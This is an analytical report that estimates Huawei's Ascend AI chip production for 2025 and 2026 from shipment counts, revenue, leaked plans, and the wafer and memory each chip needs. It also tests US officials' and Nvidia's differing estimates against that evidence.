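Factory-based estimates of Huawei's 2026 output range from 1.03 million Ascends, if no memory is smuggled, to Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Shipment counts and revenue, which don't require guesses about wafers or yield, both suggest a figure in between, roughly 1.2 million to 1.4 million.

### Shipments

The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000, less than 1 per cent lower, though they published their forecast when two-thirds of the year had passed.

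IDC's shipment figure rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Most of that growth came in 2025. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the year's total leaves at most about 510,000 for the second half, so shipments grew by only about 12 per cent in the first half of 2026.

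There is no count yet for the second half of 2026. Here are three ways of extending the first.

| Assumption about the second half | Second half | Whole of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first half | 572,000 | 1.14 million |
| Huawei keeps its 28 per cent share, and the market grows 19 per cent over the year, as IDC expects | 780,000 | 1.35 million |
| Same jump between halves as in 2025 | Up to 980,000 | Up to 1.55 million |

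A total of 1.03 million chips would require shipments to fall by a fifth in the second half. That is unlikely, because Tom's Hardware reported that full-scale shipments of the 950PR would start only then, and the 950DT was due in the fourth quarter. Adding Epoch AI's speculative smuggling scenario raises the total to 1.26 million, so smuggled HBM may account for some of the missing chips. Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* quotes industry sources as saying in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had relied increasingly on grey-market HBM since the ban, usually at several times the price paid abroad.

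The half-year count is also a check on the memory ledger. If all 572,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have used about 5.7 million of the old 16 GB stacks, twice what Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left at the start of the year. Huawei must therefore have shipped many 950PRs or single-die 910Bs by June, or had more foreign memory than the ledger shows. The 950PR is the most likely explanation, because it was in mass production from the first quarter.

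IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. It counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in a half-year when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share there had dropped to zero. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, but IDC counted 106,000 fewer accelerators from Huawei than from Nvidia. Xu may have meant more recent months, and he conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. IDC's count also leaves out the few Ascends that Huawei sells abroad, because it covers only shipments in China.

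Shipments by Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chip designer, provide another check. One of Mint's sources said the firm had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 in 2026, which implies about 50,000 in 2025. IDC put Iluvatar's shipments to all customers that year at about 50,000, so either ByteDance bought nearly everything the firm sold or IDC missed some sales.

IDC counted 1.65 million accelerators from Chinese vendors in 2025, about 840,000 of them from companies other than Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate leaves those companies enough stockpiled HBM for at most 520,000 chips with four stacks each, so at least 320,000 must have used fewer stacks, slower memory or HBM from another source.

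### Revenue

Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's AI processors brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, and that the company expected about $12 billion in 2026 from orders it had already received from firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Dividing by 800,000 chips for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026 gives about $9,400 and $8,000 per chip.

Both averages look low against known prices. Mint's sources put the 950PR at about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and the 910C board at about 90,000. By September those prices had risen to more than 80,000 and 110,000. The 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan, up 20 to 50 per cent in two months, which implies an earlier price of about 190,000. At seven yuan to the dollar, the 950PR, the cheapest of these chips, cost about $8,600 at the start of the year. If Huawei had sold 1.5 million of them at that price and no other chips, it would have earned $12.9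 billion.

The table values two estimates of 2026 output at the prices from before the increases.

| Chip | Price in yuan | Epoch AI's units | Value in yuan | Units in the smaller estimate | Value in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 60,000 | 750,000 | 45.0 billion | 750,000 | 45.0 billion |
| 910C | 90,000 | 430,000 | 38.7 billion | 170,000 | 15.3 billion |
| 950DT | 190,000 | 320,000 | 60.8 billion | 105,000 | 20.0 billion |
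| Total | | 1.5 million | 144.5 billion ($20.6 billion) | 1.03 million | 80.3 billion ($11.5 billion) |

At quoted prices, the smaller estimate seems to match the $12 billion almost exactly. But those prices overstate what Huawei receives, because large buyers get discounts and Chinese quotes often include a 13 per cent sales tax that does not count as revenue.

Patel and colleagues forecast 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs for 2025. At 90,000 yuan for a 910C and half that for a 910B, those chips would be worth $9.4 billion, but Huawei earned $7.5 billion, 80 per cent of that value. Applying the same 80 per cent to 2026 gives $16.5 billion for Epoch AI's estimate and $9.2 billion for the smaller one. Revenue of $12 billion lies between them and corresponds to about 1.2 million chips, if the mix changes evenly from one estimate to the other.

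The 910B's price is the weakest input in that calculation. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give it as 120,000 yuan, which is more than a 910C cost two years later, even though the 910C has twice the silicon. With their price, the calculation implies that Huawei received only 68 per cent of the quoted value in 2025, and the estimate for 2026 rises to about 1.35 million chips.

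The count also depends on what the revenue covers. If the $12 billion includes servers and networking equipment, less of it came from chips and the count should be lower. If it leaves out chips that Huawei installs in its own cloud, the count should be higher. The projection also dates from the spring, before the price increases and any later orders. 950DTs finished in December may not bring in revenue until 2027.

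### Leaked plans

In September 2025 people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) adds that these figures included dies Huawei already had in stock and relied on the company's own estimates of yield. The 1.6 million is therefore not a forecast of SMIC's production, and the number of new dies in it depended on yields SMIC had not yet achieved.

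The plan Bloomberg reported allows for up to 1.6 million dies. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 Ascend 950s, or 800,000 chips before packaging losses. The Wall Street Journal later gave a figure of 1.5 million chips, including about 750,000 Ascend 950s, according to World Journal. Even if all the rest were single-die 910Bs, the 1.5 million chips would need about 2.25 million dies, 40 per cent more than Bloomberg's maximum. Either Huawei raised its plan or the two outlets' sources were counting different things.

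The doubling in Bloomberg's report also implies that Huawei made only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of Patel and colleagues' figure. IDC's total of 812,000 fits either number, since 910Bs could make up the rest. But the lower number would reduce the estimate of Huawei's computing power for the year by about a quarter, from roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents to 430,000.

A production target can be too high or too low. Potkin reported in 2024 that low yields had forced Huawei to cut its targets for the 910B, but the reported target for 2025, 400,000 chips, was half of what IDC counted. People who leak plans may have reasons to overstate or understate them, and investors react to the leaks. Shares in SMIC and its rival Hua Hong rose more than 4 per cent after Bloomberg's report.

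### Orders and clusters

Buyers' orders are poor evidence of output in a shortage. Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), and Xu said the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China. Some of the orders behind the $12 billion may therefore still be unfilled. An order or public tender sets a minimum for output only once the buyer has the hardware. If Huawei has delivered 5,000 servers with eight Ascends each, it must have made at least 40,000 chips.

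Analysts can count installed clusters in the same way. A CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's 2025 system, holds 384 chips, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD planned for the end of 2026 holds 8,192. A million chips would fill about 2,600 CloudMatrix systems, far more than an outsider is likely to find. Counting clusters is therefore more useful for disproving a very low estimate than for choosing between 1.2 million and 1.5 million chips.

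The count will be too high if it treats advertised systems as installed ones. Huawei advertises a SuperCluster design with hundreds of thousands of chips, but that is the size a customer could build. The count will also be too high if it includes the same chips more than once, since they can appear in a tender, in a server maker's sales and in the announcement of a finished data centre. Even a careful count gives only a minimum for Huawei's total output over all the years it made the chips, so checking an estimate for a single year also requires installation dates.

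### When agreement means little

The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million matches Epoch AI's median but only weakly supports it, because both totals include 750,000 Ascend 950s, and that number may come from the same company plan in both cases.

The two totals agree, but they combine different numbers of new and old chips. Epoch AI's total includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, counting both versions, and 430,000 910Cs. If the Journal's 750,000 also covers both versions, Huawei would have to ship 750,000 older chips. Making that many 910Cs would take 7.5 million memory stacks, and Epoch AI thinks 2.8 million were left.

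Four figures for 2025 fall between 750,000 and 812,000, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Epoch AI's 800,000 and Patel and colleagues' 805,000 share their main inputs, and the Journal's 750,000 is only implied by the statement that 2026 would be double. IDC's count is the only one that clearly starts from sales. Several newspapers have reported IDC's figures for 2026, all from the same count.

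It helps to check whether an estimate comes from someone who could have seen the chips, such as Huawei, its packagers, its customers or its memory suppliers. An analyst who adjusts another analyst's model has not seen them and may repeat that model's errors. A second estimate adds information only if its errors could differ from those of the first.

### How past forecasts did

| Forecast | Predicted | Later evidence | Main cause of the error |
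|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, capacity of SMIC's first 7 nm factory | 30,000 wafers a month | About 20,000 at 7 nm in late 2024 | Shortage of other factory tools |
| July 2025, Huawei's output in 2025 | 400,000 chips or fewer | 812,000 shipped | TSMC's dies and foreign memory |
| September 2025, the same year | 805,000 chips | 812,000 shipped | Almost no error |
| September 2025, Huawei's output in 2026 | About 300,000 chips on Chinese HBM | 572,000 shipped by June | Slower memory and foreign HBM |

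SemiAnalysis based the 2023 forecast on SMIC's lithography scanners. There is still no agreed figure for 2024 to check forecasts against. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs, while Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped, mostly 910Bs. The higher figure fits better with IDC's count of more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025. To reach that rate, Huawei would have had to triple its output almost at once from 200,000 a year, but increase it by only about a fifth from 507,000. Huawei also had enough dies for the higher figure, which required about 630,000, because TSMC supplied at least 2 million.

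Blablová and Rahman thought Huawei might miss its 2025 target of 400,000 because SMIC's yield was worse than reported. They mentioned more than 2 million TSMC dies in a note but did not count them in the supply. Huawei could have made 800,000 910Cs from those dies alone at an 80 per cent packaging yield, so SMIC's yield affected that year's output much less than they expected.

Patel and colleagues counted the foreign dies and memory, which explains why their 2025 forecast was so accurate. In the same analysis, they also expected Huawei to be "able to make millions of chips this year", but this referred to logic capacity. Patel had similarly argued in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that SMIC could produce millions of Ascends even at a 20 per cent yield. As output forecasts, both statements would have been wrong by a factor of two or more.

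Their forecast for 2026, by contrast, was too low. They expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends than in 2025, with about 300,000 using Chinese HBM and a total below a million unless it got more foreign HBM. By the end of June Huawei had already shipped almost 600,000. The forecast of fewer than a million is harder to check because it depends on how much foreign HBM arrived after September 2025. If Huawei finishes 1.35 million chips and 230,000 of them use smuggled memory, the remaining 1.1 million or so would be slightly above the limit.

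The gap between the 300,000 and Epoch AI's 1.5 million breaks down as follows.

| Source of the difference | Chips |
|---|---|
| Forecast from Chinese HBM | 300,000 |
| Less Chinese HBM than expected | −60,000 |
| 950PRs, which probably use slower memory | +750,000 |
| 910Cs made from leftover foreign stacks | +280,000 |
| Smuggled HBM, including the stockpile it saved | +230,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.5 million |

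The 950PR accounts for about 60 per cent of the difference and foreign HBM for most of the rest. If the year's total is closer to 1.35 million, some of these additions are too large, but the 950PR is still the main reason the forecast was low. SMIC's wafers and yield did not contribute to the error, because Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make more than enough dies.

They had dismissed slower memory as an option, but Chinese technology companies wanted the 950PR, which uses it. Demand rose after DeepSeek released its V4 model, optimised for Ascend chips, in April 2026, and the 950PR became the main AI chip that China's largest technology firms were trying to buy.

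## Testing official figures: 200,000 chips in 2025 and "a few million" in 2026

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Six months later, US officials reportedly concluded that it could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. If both figures described total output, Huawei's production would have to grow at least tenfold in a year. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips in 2025 and will probably finish between 1 million and 1.5 million in 2026. The 2025 estimate was therefore about four times too low, and the 2026 estimate is probably much too high.

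### A procedure for any official number

1. Find the exact words. News reports often turn a ceiling into a forecast, or one company's chips into a whole country's.
2. Fix the unit, the year and the scope. The number could count wafers, dies or chips, and it could mean capacity, production or shipments. It may cover one model or all of them, with or without foreign parts.
3. Invert the model. Start from the claimed number of chips and work back to the wafers and memory it would take.
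4. Compare the number with independent estimates, leaving out any that simply repeat it.
5. Ask what decision the number supported, and whether the right number would have changed the argument.

The inversion is the master formula run backwards:

wafers per month = chips × dies per chip ÷ (packaging yield × die yield × dies per wafer × 12)

memory stacks = chips × stacks per chip ÷ packaging yield

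If an official says a country can make a very large number of chips, you check whether there are enough wafers and memory. A claim that the country can make only a small number needs a different check, because a country can always make fewer chips than its parts allow. You look for what would keep the factories from making more. If every part is plentiful, the claimed limit is probably too low.

### What Lutnick and Kessler said

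The 200,000 figure first came up on 4 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified to a Senate appropriations subcommittee. Senator Chris Coons asked how many advanced chips China would make that year. Lutnick replied that the Chinese claimed to be making them but were not, according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. Coons then mentioned a Financial Times report of fewer than 400,000, and Lutnick answered, "Yeah, I think probably closer to 200,000."

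That exchange doesn't establish which chips the figure covers. Neither man mentioned Huawei, and "advanced chips" could in principle include phone processors. The unit is also uncertain. Less than a minute earlier, Lutnick had said that the United States was making 200,000 wafers, then forecast 1.2 million "chips" before correcting himself to wafers. One wafer carries about 80 Ascend dies, so confusing the two can change a figure by a factor of about 80. Nothing suggests that Lutnick made this mistake in his answer about China, but spoken testimony is an unreliable source for what a figure counts.

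Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, testified eight days later to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. The chairman, Bill Huizenga, asked him whether Lutnick's 200,000 was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered Huawei alone or all Chinese AI chips. The official record is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025), Serial No. 119-24, and the fullest press account of the exchange is Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

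Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him, and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. The figure is an upper limit on one company's capacity for one product line in one year. Kessler did not say which Ascend models he was counting, or whether he included chips built from foreign dies and memory. His answer also means that he and Lutnick gave a single estimate, so Lutnick's number does not corroborate his.

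Later accounts changed the claim in small ways.

| Account | The figure as described | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | Huawei will be able to make just 200,000 | A ceiling became a single number |
| Nimitz Tech (2025), a summary of the hearing | China's production was expected to reach 200,000 | A ceiling for Huawei became a forecast for China |
| McGuire | China would make 200,000 AI chips | The same |
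| House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a letter to Lutnick | Huawei can make about 200,000 advanced chips | A ceiling became an approximate output |

Applying the 200,000 figure to all of China instead of Huawei makes a large difference. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head alone shipped about 265,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. A national total of 200,000 would be too low unless foreign foundries made a substantial share of T-Head's chips.

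### What would have stopped Huawei at 200,000

If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, the model that uses the most parts, Huawei would have to start about 286,000 packages at a packaging yield of 70 per cent. Those packages would need about 570,000 good dies. With 80 dies on a wafer, that takes about 1,500 wafers a month at a 40 per cent die yield, or 3,000 at 20 per cent.

Those wafers are 3 to 7 per cent of the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach by the end of 2025. That share is a little too low, because chips finished in 2025 came from wafers made earlier, when SMIC's capacity was smaller. Against the 20,000 a month that SMIC was making at 7 nm in late 2024, the share is 7 to 15 per cent.

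Memory would not have stopped Huawei either. The 286,000 packages need 2.3 million memory stacks, about a third of what Samsung sent to China in December 2024. Logic dies would not have been the limit, because Huawei still had between 1.4 million and 2.3 million dies from TSMC at the start of 2025, depending on which count of TSMC's output is right.

Packaging is the remaining possible limit. At 19 interposers per wafer, 286,000 packages a year require only about 1,250 interposer wafers a month. A packaging limit that low is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of more than 300,000 chips shipped in the first half of 2025. Kessler was speaking in June 2025, the last month of that period.

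### Could the figure be right on a narrower reading?

Kessler may have been counting only chips with dies made in China. With an eight-month lag, those dies came from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2024 and April 2025. If SMIC started 20,000 advanced wafers a month and used 15 per cent of them for Ascends with a 20 per cent yield, it would have made enough dies for almost exactly 200,000 910Cs. CSIS's industry sources gave the 20 per cent yield, and the 15 per cent share is consistent with Patel and colleagues' statement that a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascends.

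The same calculation with 37.5 per cent of the wafers, the share assumed earlier for Ascends, gives about 500,000 chips. So 200,000 is possible on this reading but is near the bottom of the range. Read this way, the figure also would not answer the lawmakers' question about how many AI chips China was producing. The department almost certainly knew about the TSMC dies, since government officials had told CSIS about more than 2 million of them.

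If Kessler meant chips whose memory was also Chinese, the ceiling was correct but not very useful, because fully domestic output in 2025 was at most about 20,000 chips.

If Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 covers only the 910C, it is too low. The leaked 2026 plan that Bloomberg reported implies that Huawei made about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, and Patel and colleagues forecast 653,000. The ceiling is only a third below Bloomberg's figure, however. Kessler also said "Ascend" without naming a model, and the 910B was still on sale, so he may not have meant only the 910C.

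**Very low yield.** Poor yield at SMIC could have kept domestic dies scarce, but the TSMC dies had already been made. To finish only 200,000 910Cs from the TSMC dies left at the start of the year, Huawei would have had to lose 71 to 82 per cent of its packages. Analysts estimate packaging losses at 20 to 30 per cent.

The 200,000 figure for 2025 may come from an old assessment. Some reports put Huawei's 2024 output at 200,000 910Bs, and Nvidia's estimate for that year started at the same number. Anyone drafting an assessment before the rush of Samsung memory in December 2024 could reasonably have chosen 200,000 for 2025 as well. This explanation can't be tested, because neither official gave a date or method for the estimate.

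**The ceiling was most likely simply an underestimate.** Capacity can't be smaller than output, and Huawei shipped 812,000 chips in 2025. The ceiling could be right only if Huawei had finished more than 600,000 of them before the year began, which is more than Patel and colleagues think it shipped in all of 2024. Revenue also suggests the ceiling was too low. Huawei's AI processors brought in about $7.5 billion in 2025, which over 200,000 chips would be $37,500 each, nearly three times the quoted price of a 910C.

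Officials may well have had secret evidence about SMIC's factories, and it may have been good. Even with good evidence, the easiest way to get the total wrong is to leave out foreign dies and memory, as some outside analysts did for the same year.

### The objection, and the people who used the number

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the reported 200,000 was "significantly off the mark". They argued that SMIC needed only a small share of its wafers to make more than a million Ascend dies, and could make a couple of million if it allocated more. This is a fair reply to Kessler, who had spoken of capacity, but it is weaker evidence of how many chips Huawei would finish, since SMIC might have kept using those wafers for phones. Patel and colleagues' count of TSMC dies and stockpiled memory is better evidence, and it produced their very accurate forecast of 805,000.

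By then the official number was already in use. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, wrote to Lutnick to oppose sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. He compared Kessler's figure of 200,000 with the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies were expected to deploy that year. If 812,000 is used instead, the American total is still 17 times larger, so the point about national scale holds despite the error.

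Another of the letter's arguments did depend on the 200,000 figure. Moolenaar wrote that blocking the H20 was unlikely to push Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, because Chinese firms couldn't match Nvidia's scale. Nvidia sold about 2.2 million chips in China in 2025, by the count in Tom's Hardware. Huawei's 200,000 would have been 9 per cent of that, but its actual shipments were 37 per cent. Huawei was still well behind, but it was a much more serious alternative than the letter assumed.

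McGuire used Kessler's figure more safely. He listed it beside higher estimates but built his scenarios on 400,000 and 800,000 chips, so his comparison with Nvidia did not depend on that figure.

### "A few million" 910Cs

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. The next day an anonymous person familiar with the deliberations explained why to Bloomberg, which published the account in *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Climateer Investing's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) contains a long extract.

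According to this person, officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as NVL72, Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwell chips. They had also concluded that Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, which gave the decision some urgency.

This is much weaker evidence than Kessler's testimony. It is a reporter's paraphrase of one unnamed person's account of an unpublished document or briefing. The year and the chip model are clear but the quantity is vague, although "a few million" can hardly mean less than two million. "Capable of producing" could mean that SMIC could make the dies or that Huawei could finish the chips.

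The table inverts two and three million 910Cs at a 70 per cent packaging yield.

| Requirement | 2 million 910Cs | 3 million 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Good logic dies | 5.7 million | 8.6 million |
| Wafers a month at 40% die yield | 14,900 | 22,300 |
| Wafers a month at 20% die yield | 29,800 | 44,600 |
| Memory stacks before packaging losses | 16 million | 24 million |
| Memory stacks including packaging losses | 22.9 million | 34.3 million |

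SMIC could perhaps make enough dies. At the shares assumed earlier, Ascend chips finished in 2026 would get between 8,300 and 15,900 wafers a month. Two million 910Cs would need a number within that range at a 40 per cent yield, but more than its upper end at 30 per cent. Huawei could free up more wafers by making fewer phone processors, and Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could supply dies for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a limit. Moolenaar cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first, which would also help.

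China did not have enough memory to make a few million 910Cs in 2026. It had bought about 13 million memory stacks before the ban, and Huawei had already used most of its share. Two million 910Cs would need more than those 13 million stacks, even if no packages failed. Huawei had at most about 2.8 million old stacks left for 2026, and forecasts of Chinese production ranged from 2 million to 7 million stacks.

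CXMT would have had to make the other 20 million stacks. At about 20 working stacks per wafer, that is a million wafers, or some 84,000 a month for a year. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 30,000 a month only at the end of 2026, and later news suggests it was slower. Epoch AI's speculative scenario for smuggling adds only about 230,000 chips, too few to close the gap.

The officials were probably right, and agreed with Patel and colleagues, if they had concluded only that SMIC could make enough logic dies for a few million 910Cs. Somebody between the analyst and the reporter could easily have dropped the condition "if Huawei had the memory". The original assessment may instead have counted dies, in which case "a few million" would mean half as many chips. But even two million dies would have needed 8 million memory stacks, at four per die, and Huawei could have obtained that many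 only if the most optimistic forecast of Chinese production had come true.

Other estimates available that month were much lower. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compared the officials' conclusion with Huawei's reported plan for 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's model later gave a lower estimate of 430,000 910Cs for the whole year, and Huawei shipped 572,000 Ascends of all kinds in the first half.

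### Nvidia's estimate

The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) describes a report that Nvidia gave the government in 2025 while lobbying for permission to sell to China. Nvidia estimated that Huawei sold 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and forecast a million for 2025. It expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 910Cs in total by the end of 2026 and to be producing 50,000 a month by then. It also expected SMIC to be making several million 910Bs by 2027.

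Fifty thousand a month is 600,000 a year, the same as Huawei's reported plan. The December assessment was therefore at least three times as high as Nvidia's forecast, even though Nvidia stood to gain most from a high figure. It isn't clear whether officials used Nvidia's report. If they did, "several million" 910Bs in 2027 could have turned into "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, but that is a guess.

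Nvidia's numbers can also be checked by working out how much memory they require. Allowing for packaging losses, 600,000 910Cs need 6.9 million memory stacks, about the same as the most optimistic central forecasts for all of China's HBM in 2026. The forecast of several million 910Bs is about SMIC, which makes dies, not finished chips, and could certainly make that many dies. Three million finished 910Bs would need 17 million stacks, which CXMT has little chance of making in 2027.

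The report claimed more than its figures supported. It warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", but it gave no date and didn't mention that Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's. Nvidia made about 4.5 million chips in 2025, most of them several times as fast as a 910C. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist who supports the controls, told The Wire China that Huawei was a real threat but not in the way Nvidia claimed. Nvidia declined to comment on the report, and its spokesperson pointed to leading Chinese models that run on domestic hardware.

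### The chairman's letter

Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick again on 12 December, this time to question the "few million" figure. In the letter, from the House Select Committee on China, he asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the H200 decision. It is unclear whether Commerce gave one.

Moolenaar accepted that CloudMatrix outperforms Nvidia's system but pointed out that it uses more than five times as many chips. That matters a lot when chips are scarce. Two million 910Cs would fill about 5,200 CloudMatrix systems. In McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei makes fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, plus about 600 of its larger Ascend 950 systems, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks.

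On quantity, his doubts that Chinese factories could make a few million 910Cs were justified. But the letter has errors that run the other way:

- It describes nearly 3 million "chips" that TSMC made for a Huawei shell company. Those were dies, enough for about half as many 910Cs.
- It assumes that losing TSMC had an immediate effect, although Huawei probably had hundreds of thousands of TSMC dies left at the end of 2025.
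- It treats a less capable successor to the 910C as a tacit admission that Chinese foundries couldn't make the 910C in volume. That may be true of the 910C, but a smaller chip is also a way to make more chips, as the Ascend 950 shows.

Moolenaar gave no production figure of his own in this letter. In July he had quoted the department's figure of 200,000 chips with approval, and in December he disputed an assessment at least ten times as high, attributed to the same administration. His request that officials explain the difference was reasonable, whichever figure was closer to the truth.

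### Later American figures

Kessler returned to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026. His prepared testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) contains no estimate of Chinese chip output. It deals mainly with penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and with a request to more than double the enforcement budget. Legis1, a service that covers Congress, reports that he told the committee very few H200s had shipped to China, although the department had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion. Its account mentions no new figure for Huawei, so neither the 200,000 nor the "few million" figure seems to have been publicly corrected at the hearing.

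The small number of H200 shipments does not necessarily mean that Huawei could already supply what China needed, because a government can turn down a foreign chip to protect its own industry while its companies go short. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said within days of the decision that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). McGuire thought that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Prices fit a shortage better than a glut. Tom's Hardware reported a rise of about 20 per cent for the 950PR after the release of DeepSeek V4, and prices were still climbing in September.

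Moolenaar said in 2026, in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, that Huawei had "proudly announced" it would make 750,000 950PRs, and that these came to less than one week of American output after adjusting for quality.

The arithmetic is right. The 750,000 950PRs equal about 379,000 H100s, and IFP's forecast of American output for 2026 works out at roughly 500,000 H100 equivalents a week. Huawei's 950PRs for the year therefore match between five and six days of American production. The 750,000 figure is less certain than the statement implies, because Tom's Hardware describes it as a target that Huawei reportedly set.

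### Chinese claims

Chinese companies and officials have been more willing to talk about progress than to say how many chips they make. Two days before Kessler's testimony, Reuters ran a story whose headline said the US was exaggerating Huawei's AI chip achievements, quoting Huawei's chief executive via Chinese state media. Moolenaar's December letter cites the same story as evidence that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a real competitor to Nvidia's chips. Huawei can promote its chips to customers and play them down to governments that might tighten controls.

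In September 2025 Huawei published a schedule of its chips through 2028. It gives the speeds, memory and dates that an analyst needs for d and s in the master formula, but not volumes. Huawei later admitted that it could not meet demand in China. The admission doesn't include a number either, but it is more useful because it counts against any claim that Huawei had millions of chips to spare, and a company has little commercial reason to invent a shortage of its own product for long.

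SMIC's published capacity is easy to misuse as a measure of AI chip output. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the state-run Global Times, lists it among signs of progress in AI hardware. Capacity was about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. The increase equals about 44,000 wafers of 300 mm, four times what Ascend chips probably used in 2025, but SMIC doesn't disclose how much of it is 7 nm. The article also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who says that new factories have expanded production of mainstream chips and that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

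### Whose number, and for what

Most of these figures came from somebody with a case to make.

| Who gave the number | Claim | What it supported | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | At most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | The value of export controls, and a bigger budget to enforce them | 812,000 shipped |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 Ascends in 2025, fewer in 2026 | Tighter controls on memory | 812,000 shipped in 2025, 572,000 by June 2026 |
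| Nvidia | 1 million sold in 2025 | Permission to sell to China | 812,000 shipped |
| US officials, through Bloomberg's source | A few million 910Cs in 2026 | The decision to allow H200 sales | 572,000 Ascends of all models by June |

Kessler had reasons to give either a low number or a high one. A low number suggested that the controls were working, but a high one would have better supported his request to Congress for $303 million, which Axios reports he called the largest investment in his bureau's history. He gave a low number and told lawmakers not to take comfort from it, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. Representative Ami Bera called the 200,000 surprisingly small and asked how both the number and the warning could be true.

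Supporters of H200 sales had an interest in a high estimate, because a ban achieves little if Huawei can replace the chips Nvidia doesn't sell, and opponents had an interest in a low one. Both sides also had honest reasons to believe their figures. An official who studies SMIC's logic capacity finds room for millions of dies, while one who studies China's memory supply finds enough for very few finished chips.

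A source's motive is a poor guide to its accuracy. Nvidia, with billions of dollars at stake, was about 23 per cent too high for 2025, while the Commerce Department, which had access to intelligence and no chips to sell, was about 75 per cent too low. A known interest still helps in deciding which input to check first. When a chip seller or its supporters give a high number, the first input to check is memory, because that is where a claim based on logic dies usually fails. When the agency that runs the controls gives a low number, it is better to start with the foreign parts that entered the country before the controls took effect.
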